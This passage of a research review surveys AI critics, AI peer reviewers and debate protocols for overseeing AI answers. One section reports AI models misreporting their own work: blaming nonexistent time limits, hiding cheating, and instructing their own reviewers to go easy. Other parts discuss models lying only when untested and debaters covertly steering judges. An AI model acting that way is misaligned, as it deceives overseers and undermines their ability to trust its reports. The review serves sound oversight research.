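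| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verifies its claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic was present, and they summarised its disagreement as testimony.

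It is disputed whether checking answers is easier than producing them, but it was for these models. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This was equally true in the pairings where the critic made no difference, so easier checking is not enough for a critic to help, and the critic must also have knowledge that the judge lacks.

Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Giving the judge a second consultant instead of a critic also did not close the gap on the programming problems. One independent criticism may therefore be enough for a single verdict, and it takes much less work than a long debate.

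Five pairings are a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, and that alone might explain the result. The judges in those pairings scored within three points of the critic's own score, so the critic's ability may limit how much a judge can gain. The researchers could compare critic with judge only because they had the right answers. On a hard-to-check question, nobody can directly measure whether the critic is better than the judge.

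### Critics of scientific papers

Peer review is closer to the questions that have no answer key. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated how significant the correct ones were, and judged whether those with at least some significance came with enough evidence.

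On a combined measure of all three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but more of their correct ones were significant and well supported. About 26% of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers could submit at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. This limit may have helped the models by making them leave out weaker points.

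One AI criticism in the study concerned a paper on simulating molecules. The critic quoted a line of the paper's code and reported that it crashes when the input is a singular matrix. Anyone with the code can reproduce such a crash, but judging whether it threatens the paper's results takes knowledge of the field, and the AI reviewers were often weak at this. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers, or exaggerating minor issues.

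Two AI reviewers also shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI critic therefore adds less than a second person would, and if an AI also wrote the paper, the critics may share its blind spots. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human reviewers but shouldn't replace them. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) found a similar split in reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers more often criticised a paper's framing and contribution, while AI reviewers more often set out explicit arguments. Instructing the AI to raise an expert's concerns mostly strengthened its existing tendencies.

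Ratings of this kind show how good the stated criticisms are, but reveal little about how many faults the critic missed. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to train a critic both to make good criticisms and to miss fewer faults. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, about 62% from human reviewers and the rest from an AI model. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated 45% of the criticisms as not sound, meaning that it could not confirm their premises were correct. It rated only 27% as both sound and serious enough to cast doubt on a main claim.

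The 27% became the list of known serious faults. A critic's precision is the share of its criticisms that are sound and serious, and its recall is the share of the known faults that it finds. Ryu and colleagues trained a small model, PaperCritic, by rewarding it for both precision and recall.

| Critic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% |
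| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| PaperCritic without the reward for soundness | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| PaperCritic without the reward for finding known faults | 65.0% | 10.3% |

PaperCritic had the best balance between finding faults and making sound criticisms, but Opus 5 found many more of the known faults. A judge who can quickly recognise a bad criticism might prefer Opus 5 and discard seven out of ten of its points, while one who cannot is probably safer with PaperCritic. The last two rows show the results of training without one of the two rewards. Without the reward for soundness, the critic produced mostly bad criticisms, and without the reward for finding faults, it became so cautious that it missed nine in ten of them.

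GPT-5.4 both graded these results and labeled the training data, so PaperCritic may partly have learned to match GPT-5.4's judgments. PaperCritic still scored higher than the other two models when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading. The recall figures count only faults that somebody had already found. Three human experts who rated a sample of the criticisms agreed with one another only moderately, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them to about the same degree.

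### Critics that believe the write-up

Reviewers of a long project usually see both the work and the author's description of it. Greenblatt, who regularly had AI models review other models' output, found that a reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and to distrust any existing description. On harder tasks, the descriptions often misled it. The models that had done the work excused missing parts as "future work" or a documented limitation, or blamed time limits that did not exist, and the reviewers often accepted these excuses.

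Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless they were told to look for it and what kind to look for. Write-ups occasionally fooled even reviewers whose instructions named the exact type of cheating involved. Some models launched their own reviewers and gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' opinions could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better.

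One person's experience doesn't show how common these failures are. But if they are common, they make critics less useful, because a person who has to tell the critic what to look for must already have thought of the fault. For example, after somebody discovers one revealing file name, it is easy to tell every critic to check file names, but that doesn't help critics find the next unexpected fault. A company can also take simpler precautions, such as writing the reviewer's instructions itself and showing the reviewer the code and logs before the author's summary.

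### Right verdict, wrong reason

Most experiments count a critic as successful if the judge reaches the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also check whether anyone has found the real error. Suppose a critic rejects the fifty honesty experiments because fifty is too few. The agent runs two hundred more with the same revealing file name, and the critic and judge both accept the result. The critic was right to reject the first fifty, but it missed the problem with the file name, so the mistake remained.

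A critic that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may have been lucky. For instance, it might have learned to object to clumsy explanations, which could coincide with errors in a set of test questions. It would then fail to catch the well-written wrong answers that training on human approval tends to produce.

To test for this, Recchia and colleagues collected worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Experts marked where the flawed solutions went wrong or explained why. For the science questions, they also revised most of the flawed solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, eight models tried to tell the sound solutions from the flawed ones and to name the errors. Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and GPT-4o were about equally good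 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse at naming the errors, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would have missed.

The hardest task used arguments about computer programs that reached the correct verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault 40% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Human experts often disagreed about these cases, so some of the faults may have been ambiguous. Newer models may also do better. Such arguments are common, however. When GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on 648 programs, human annotators found problems in 323 of its arguments.

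### Surviving every critic

Researchers who want to compare AI models on very hard questions may have no correct answers to check the models' answers against. For such cases, Marro and colleagues propose critique-resilient benchmarking, which counts an answer as correct if rival models fail to find a fault in it that judges uphold.

One model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models look for faults in both. If the judges uphold even one fault, the question is discarded. The other models answer each remaining question, and its author critiques their answers. The two sides can argue over an alleged fault for up to five turns each. The judges, a panel of models not involved in the dispute, then vote. If they disagree, a person has to decide only whether that particular fault is real.

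Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 possible answers. The human work took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. It also hardly changed when a weak model such as GPT-3.5 made the decisions instead of people. GPT-3.5 was the worst of the eight at answering the questions, so this is good evidence that judging a named fault can be much easier than solving the problem.

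An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. Marro and colleagues compared 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had refuted, with both answers in each pair responding to the same question. In 160 pairs the answers contradicted each other, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Contradictions were most common in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 (14% to 18%) and rare between the strongest models (at most 0.4%). Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. They may be right, but the comparison cannot detect mistakes that both models make, because those do not produce contradictions.

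A wrong answer can survive because no critic notices the fault, because a critic detects it but cannot put it into words, or because the judge wrongly dismisses a good objection. The method also rejects any answer, even a correct one, that leaves out so much that a judge cannot check it in the available time. This rule keeps a model from winning by being incomprehensible, but it makes the method a test of whether an answer can be checked as well as whether it is correct.

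The result also depends on the critics. An answer that passes with today's models as critics may fail with next year's, even though its truth has not changed. Physicists' belief in the aether, for example, would probably have passed a test like this for much of the nineteenth century. Marro and colleagues see this dependence on the critics as an advantage, because researchers can rerun old questions with stronger ones. It is less reassuring for a company that has to decide now whether to release a model.

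The method suits mathematics because critics can usually point to a definite error. The claim that a model is honest is harder to refute. A critic could show that the fifty experiments were badly designed, but that would defeat only the agent's argument, since the model might still be honest. To refute the conclusion itself, the critic would need to catch the model in a lie. If the model lies only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, critics may never be able to refute the false conclusion that it is honest.

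## Debate: the rules and what has been proved about them

A critic's objection can be as hard to judge as the answer it attacks. The AI that gave the answer may dispute the objection, the critic may find a fault in the reply, and the judge may be unable to settle any of these points alone. Debate lets the exchange continue until it reaches a point that the judge can settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly.

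### The rules of the game

Two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. They each state an answer, which may be the same, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win, typically by having a model play against a copy of itself. After training, a user can take the model's answer without running a debate.

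In an example from Irving and colleagues, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that express passport service takes only two weeks. Debaters are held to their original answers. If Alice had instead switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali would still have beaten Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, because the judge follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every point for and against every destination.

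A single line of argument can be enough for the judge to decide, because each debater has a reason to attack where the other is weakest. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

### Finding one wrong number among 1,024

A judge can catch a lie about a long sum without redoing the work. Suppose Alice claims to know the total of 1,024 listed numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. Bob disputes her total. Alice must then state a separate total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her original figure. If that figure is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge checks against the list.

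| Splits so far | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total for them | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 5,127 | 5,120 |
| 1 | 512 | 2,552 | 2,548 |
| 2 | 256 | 1,294 | 1,290 |
| 3 | 128 | 633 | 631 |
| 9 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The judge never sees the last column. Alice can divide her error between the halves however she likes, but she can't make it disappear. The judge does ten small additions and looks up one number. A list of about a million numbers would take only twenty splits. If Alice's total is right and she answers honestly throughout, Bob can't win, because every figure he disputes is correct. Her best strategy is therefore to give the right total at the start.

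Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know at every split which half is wrong. The obvious way to find out is to add up the numbers himself.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used the same halving method to count prime numbers and proved a general result about what such a judge can decide. Computer scientists rate a method by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. The work grows like n² or n³ in polynomial time and like 2ⁿ in exponential time. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. In the theorem, a polynomial-time program takes the place of a human judge with limited time.

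Working alone, this judge can decide the problems in P. If one AI can show it a solution to check, it can decide the problems in NP. An opponent extends its reach further. Alice makes a move, Bob looks for a reply that defeats it, and Alice wins if there isn't one. A longer debate tests a longer chain of the same kind:

there is a move x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a move x₃ such that, for every reply x₄, and so on, the judge accepts.

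Any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, can be put in this form. So if both debaters play perfectly and can make polynomially many moves, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns. A beginner could not work this out alone, but can learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score.

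The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a version in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s steps, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps, although Alice still has to write down every result. The paper proves that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the size of the input.

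Irving and colleagues describe the connection with complexity theory as an analogy. The PSPACE theorem holds only under conditions that a real debate may not meet:

- Both debaters play perfectly, which could take more computing power than any real machine has.
- The judge follows a fixed rule and makes no mistakes about the final point.
- The question has an exact definition, and so does the way in which answers to smaller questions settle it.
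- The judge can look up the disputed fact, and neither debater can fake it. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.
- The debaters really are opponents, and training actually finds the best way to play.

The halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose a series of random events that are each plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely outcome, and Bob would have no single false step to point to.

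### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2019, OpenAI researchers had human experts debate physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded by making each round focus on a single claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague wording, insisting that they had meant whatever suited them best.

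To stop this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what came later, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit the claim now in dispute, and the debater can show the judge any contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which even checking a solution can take exponential time.

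*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the next problem, obfuscated arguments, which no change of rules fixed. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong conclusion in which a few steps are false and neither debater knows which ones. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but for some other reason that doesn't help them find the false steps.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a huge number is not prime without finding any of its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to know which half contains a factor. If he could keep doing this as the range was halved again and again, he could find the factor.

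The same problem defeats the halving strategy for the 1,024 numbers. Suppose Bob knows from a reliable bank statement that Alice's total is wrong, but has no time to add up the list. If exactly one number is wrong and he guesses at each split, his chance of reaching it is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If he misses it, the judge looks up a correct number and accepts the false total. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that Bob has enough computing power to find the wrong half every time. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, but that doesn't help Bob, because she doesn't need to find it.

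The judge can't just trust Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of their honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement they noted over any final claim was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. If 30 claims each had an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 29%. A judge would therefore have to distinguish 96% from near certainty, which would be hard for anyone.

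Barnes and Christiano do not think the prime number example would cause trouble in practice, since judges could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They picked a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer they were defending was right, and had about an even chance of being true if that answer was wrong. Then they defended that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, a dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any answer.

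This greatly weakens the theoretical case for debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can also make random choices. In practice, the argument has to be either short enough for the debaters to check in full or sound enough overall that a few errors would not matter. Later researchers have developed both options.

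### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the debaters to be able to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. When one debater presents such an argument, the other can check every step, and if it finds a false one, the judge asks a person about that step alone. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to T log T. The honest debater still wins when its opponent has unlimited computing power.

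One example is an AI that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. With this method, people would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

A fixed number of human judgments can still be enormous. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so one version of the protocol samples their judgments repeatedly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the formula for the number of samples, which depends on K, a measure of how strongly the final answer responds to small shifts in people's judgments. With K = 1, the formula gives at least 19 million judgments of one disputed step. A less cautious proof might reduce this figure, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that a small number is enough.

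The more basic limitation is that the AI must write out its whole argument. An AI may have a short argument that relies on concepts people don't share, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a person could judge may be too long for any AI to produce. Under the same rule, a programmer would have to document why every piece of code works before anyone questioned it. Letting the debaters expand only the disputed parts would avoid this work, but it would also allow obfuscated arguments again.

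### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that claim in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave earlier, and Alice predicted the direction of the change, she earns a reward proportional to the difference. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

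Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off, so she earns little. After another round of the same kind, his error is about one percentage point. Bob can do this without knowing where the flaw is, but Alice needs to know which of his estimates are wrong to earn more.

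This creates a danger for honest provers, because Bob could defeat a good argument by expressing slight doubt about every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable. Let ε be the highest chance that any one of the smaller claims has a different answer from the true one. An argument is ρ-stable if

the chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most studies do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 100.

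Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a known minimum reward if its argument is stable and it can answer every smaller claim. They also prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject a correct but unstable argument, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

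The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular one may be wrong. Bob's extra work rises steeply with the number of smaller claims, q, because the bound includes a factor of 2³𐞥. For ten claims, this factor is over a billion, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used an incorrect definition of stability, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

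### When one wrong judgment changes the conclusion

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with simpler rules for the same kind of argument. Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, with higher odds for the parts that matter more, and the debate moves on to that part.

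Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when in fact most do not. She must then be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues think judges should be very suspicious of a conclusion this delicate if it rests on imprecise human judgments.

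An argument may have several levels, with each part divided into smaller parts. If the sensitivity at each of d levels is at most ρ, a false claim has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing each time the debaters run the protocol. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If the argument and each of its parts split into 99 at every level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

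The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the prover-estimator version Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it has access only to people's judgments and not to how they reach them. Sensitive arguments therefore take a lot of work to check, whatever rules the debaters follow.

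The sum of 1,024 numbers is one of them. Her total is right only if both halves are right, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, and ten splits multiply the work by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If Bob can't tell which half is wrong, the new protocol saves no work compared with looking at every number. The protocol helps with conclusions that have many independent pieces of support, and much less with reasoning in which every step has to be correct.

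### Honest debaters can still mislead, and training may not produce them

A debate can do harm even when it ends in the right verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements, and so can choose the set that also serves some other aim. For instance, an AI could correctly argue that a safety report contains an error while choosing examples that make the judge think better of a different system.

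They demonstrate this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where a debater has to report probabilities only to within a certain tolerance. The debater can shift each report slightly to pass on information about an unrelated question and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers added a check for shifts that persist over several rounds. This restricts the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it does not prevent a debater from influencing the judge in other ways.

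In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) question whether worst-case complexity is the right way to think about debate. They doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, and expect AI's advantage over people to come mostly from what it has learned about the world. The complexity theorems show that a winning honest strategy exists, but a model still has to find it in training. The model also has to learn which arguments the judge accepts, and it receives only the judge's verdicts, not the true answers.

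Lechner and colleagues constructed an example in which two opposing debaters could give the wrong answer half the time, even though each was playing sensibly by its own measure. Two cooperating debaters made at most one mistake. They also showed that k wrong verdicts in learning from debate can cause many times k mistakes, whereas k wrong labels in ordinary learning from labelled examples need not cause many more than k. The multiple depends on how hard the problem was to learn in the first place. These are deliberately awkward cases, and nobody knows how closely the training of real language models resembles them. But they show that proving honesty wins the game does not prove that training will produce honest debaters.

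### What the theorems need from the judge

The doubly-efficient, prover-estimator and sensitivity-based protocols treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any sufficiently small question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that formal analyses of debate take these judgments to define what is correct. Even a perfect debate would therefore produce the answer these judgments imply, which may not be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems their protocol leaves open.

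Occasional mistakes are easier to deal with, but they add up. Zhang and colleagues analyse a person who checks an argument from a single AI and may carry out a check wrongly. More checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but each one adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. If the person performs each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the claim if any check fails, a true claim would pass 20 checks only about 67% of the time.

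Irving and colleagues had similar concerns about judges in 2018. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, and a judge might follow any three statements in a row but lose track of a hundred. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the last disputed step might still contain words that the judge had never seen. They suggested choosing better judges, training them or taking a majority vote. They also suggested identifying the questions that people can't judge reliably.

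Questions come closest to meeting these requirements when they are hard only because there is too much to read. Examples are questions about a long contract or a large program whose individual parts a competent person can judge. Some questions about the fifty honesty experiments also fit this description, such as whether a file name revealed that the experiment was a test.

The conclusion that the model is honest does not meet the theorems' conditions. They require everyone to agree on how the answers to the smaller questions settle the larger one, and there is no agreed rule for getting from "it told the truth in these tests" to "it is honest". The debaters could argue about what the rule should be, but the judge would then have to decide how well good behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere, and the company could not rely on people to judge that in the first place.

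## Debate in experiments: judging answers and training models

The theorems about debate assume a judge who never gets the final point wrong. Real judges sometimes do, and experimenters can measure how often by using questions whose answers they already know. Most of these experiments test whether reading a debate helps someone judge an answer. Only a few train a model on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

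### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters argued over questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, for one turn in one experiment and two in the other. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either experiment.

Later researchers did not let the judge read the story at all. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments, described the design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge certified quotations from it. The comparison is again consultancy, but here the lone adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Each question has two possible answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

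*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported gains with AI debaters, and its human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

Hiding the story from the judge gives the debaters an advantage like the one a more capable AI would have, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the question is whether a character knew about a theft, and one debater quotes a line in which she describes it. That line gives the judge the answer, and a search tool with access to the story could have found it too. Some of the gain therefore comes from retrieving evidence and would occur even if debate did not improve the judge's reasoning. A reviewer of the fifty honesty experiments, by contrast, may have every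 file and still not know what the results imply.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using AI models as judges. In some tasks, only the debaters could see a text. In the others, which included mathematics, science and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model. When the text was hidden from the judge, judges did better with a debate than alone, but no better than judges who could read the text. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed, and debate gave at most a small advantage over the judge answering alone.

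Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They also let the adviser argue for the answer it would choose itself. A lone adviser then convinced the judge just as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judge followed its wrong choices much less often and its right choices slightly less often.

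### Judges who already have an opinion

The judge may also start out mistaken. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict, read three rounds of argument written by GPT-4o and had a chance to ask questions, and then gave a second verdict.

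| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both the mainstream judges and the sceptics about seven points more accurate. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, because advisers talked them out of right answers in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% in debate. Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

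The accuracy of consultancy depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues found that judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded to advice the same way whatever the adviser's record, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would lead them to more right answers than the debates did. The case for debate is therefore strongest when nobody knows whether the adviser is reliable, as when a company is testing a model's honesty.

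The debaters and advisers also had reference sources that the judges could not see. As with the hidden stories, the experiment cannot separate better judgment from access to more evidence.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs about science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. The debaters had no hidden text and argued from what the model already knew. For each subject, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for early research and then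 decided that such flights were not viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false statement.

The experiment used 507 people in five conditions, with roughly equal numbers holding true and false general beliefs about their subject. The main debate result comes from 92 of them, who chose a statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The number who were right rose from 38 before the debate to 53 afterwards, with 19 people switching from a wrong answer to a right one and four switching from right to wrong.

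| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 judges | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the condition had no real effect. The researchers adjusted it for the number of tests they ran. For the related question, the judges answered different questions before and after, so the researchers tested whether accuracy afterwards was above chance.

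Debate helped most among judges who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, although this subgroup is too small for its gain to be significant by itself. The final accuracy of all 92 judges, 57.6%, is less impressive than the improvement. It is not clearly better than guessing, because the margin of error for a group that size is about ten points. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and it finished only nine points above it.

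The judges in the third row read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same subject. If a debate has convinced someone that supersonic airliners existed, that person should also do better on a question about a crash involving one. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference between the two conditions could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the experiment has not shown that corrections transfer to related questions.

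Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though slightly fewer of them were right afterwards. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger sample that also included people who later discussed the debate, 74% of judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right, compared with 61% of all judges.

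The voting results come from a reanalysis that sorted 216 judges into groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their separate answers as votes. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority was. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but they became more confident.

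### AI models as judges

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge usually has to be an AI. Carro and colleagues therefore gave the same debates to a range of AI judges.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
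| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell to the level of guessing. Consultancy also made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, so debate had no clear advantage for that judge.

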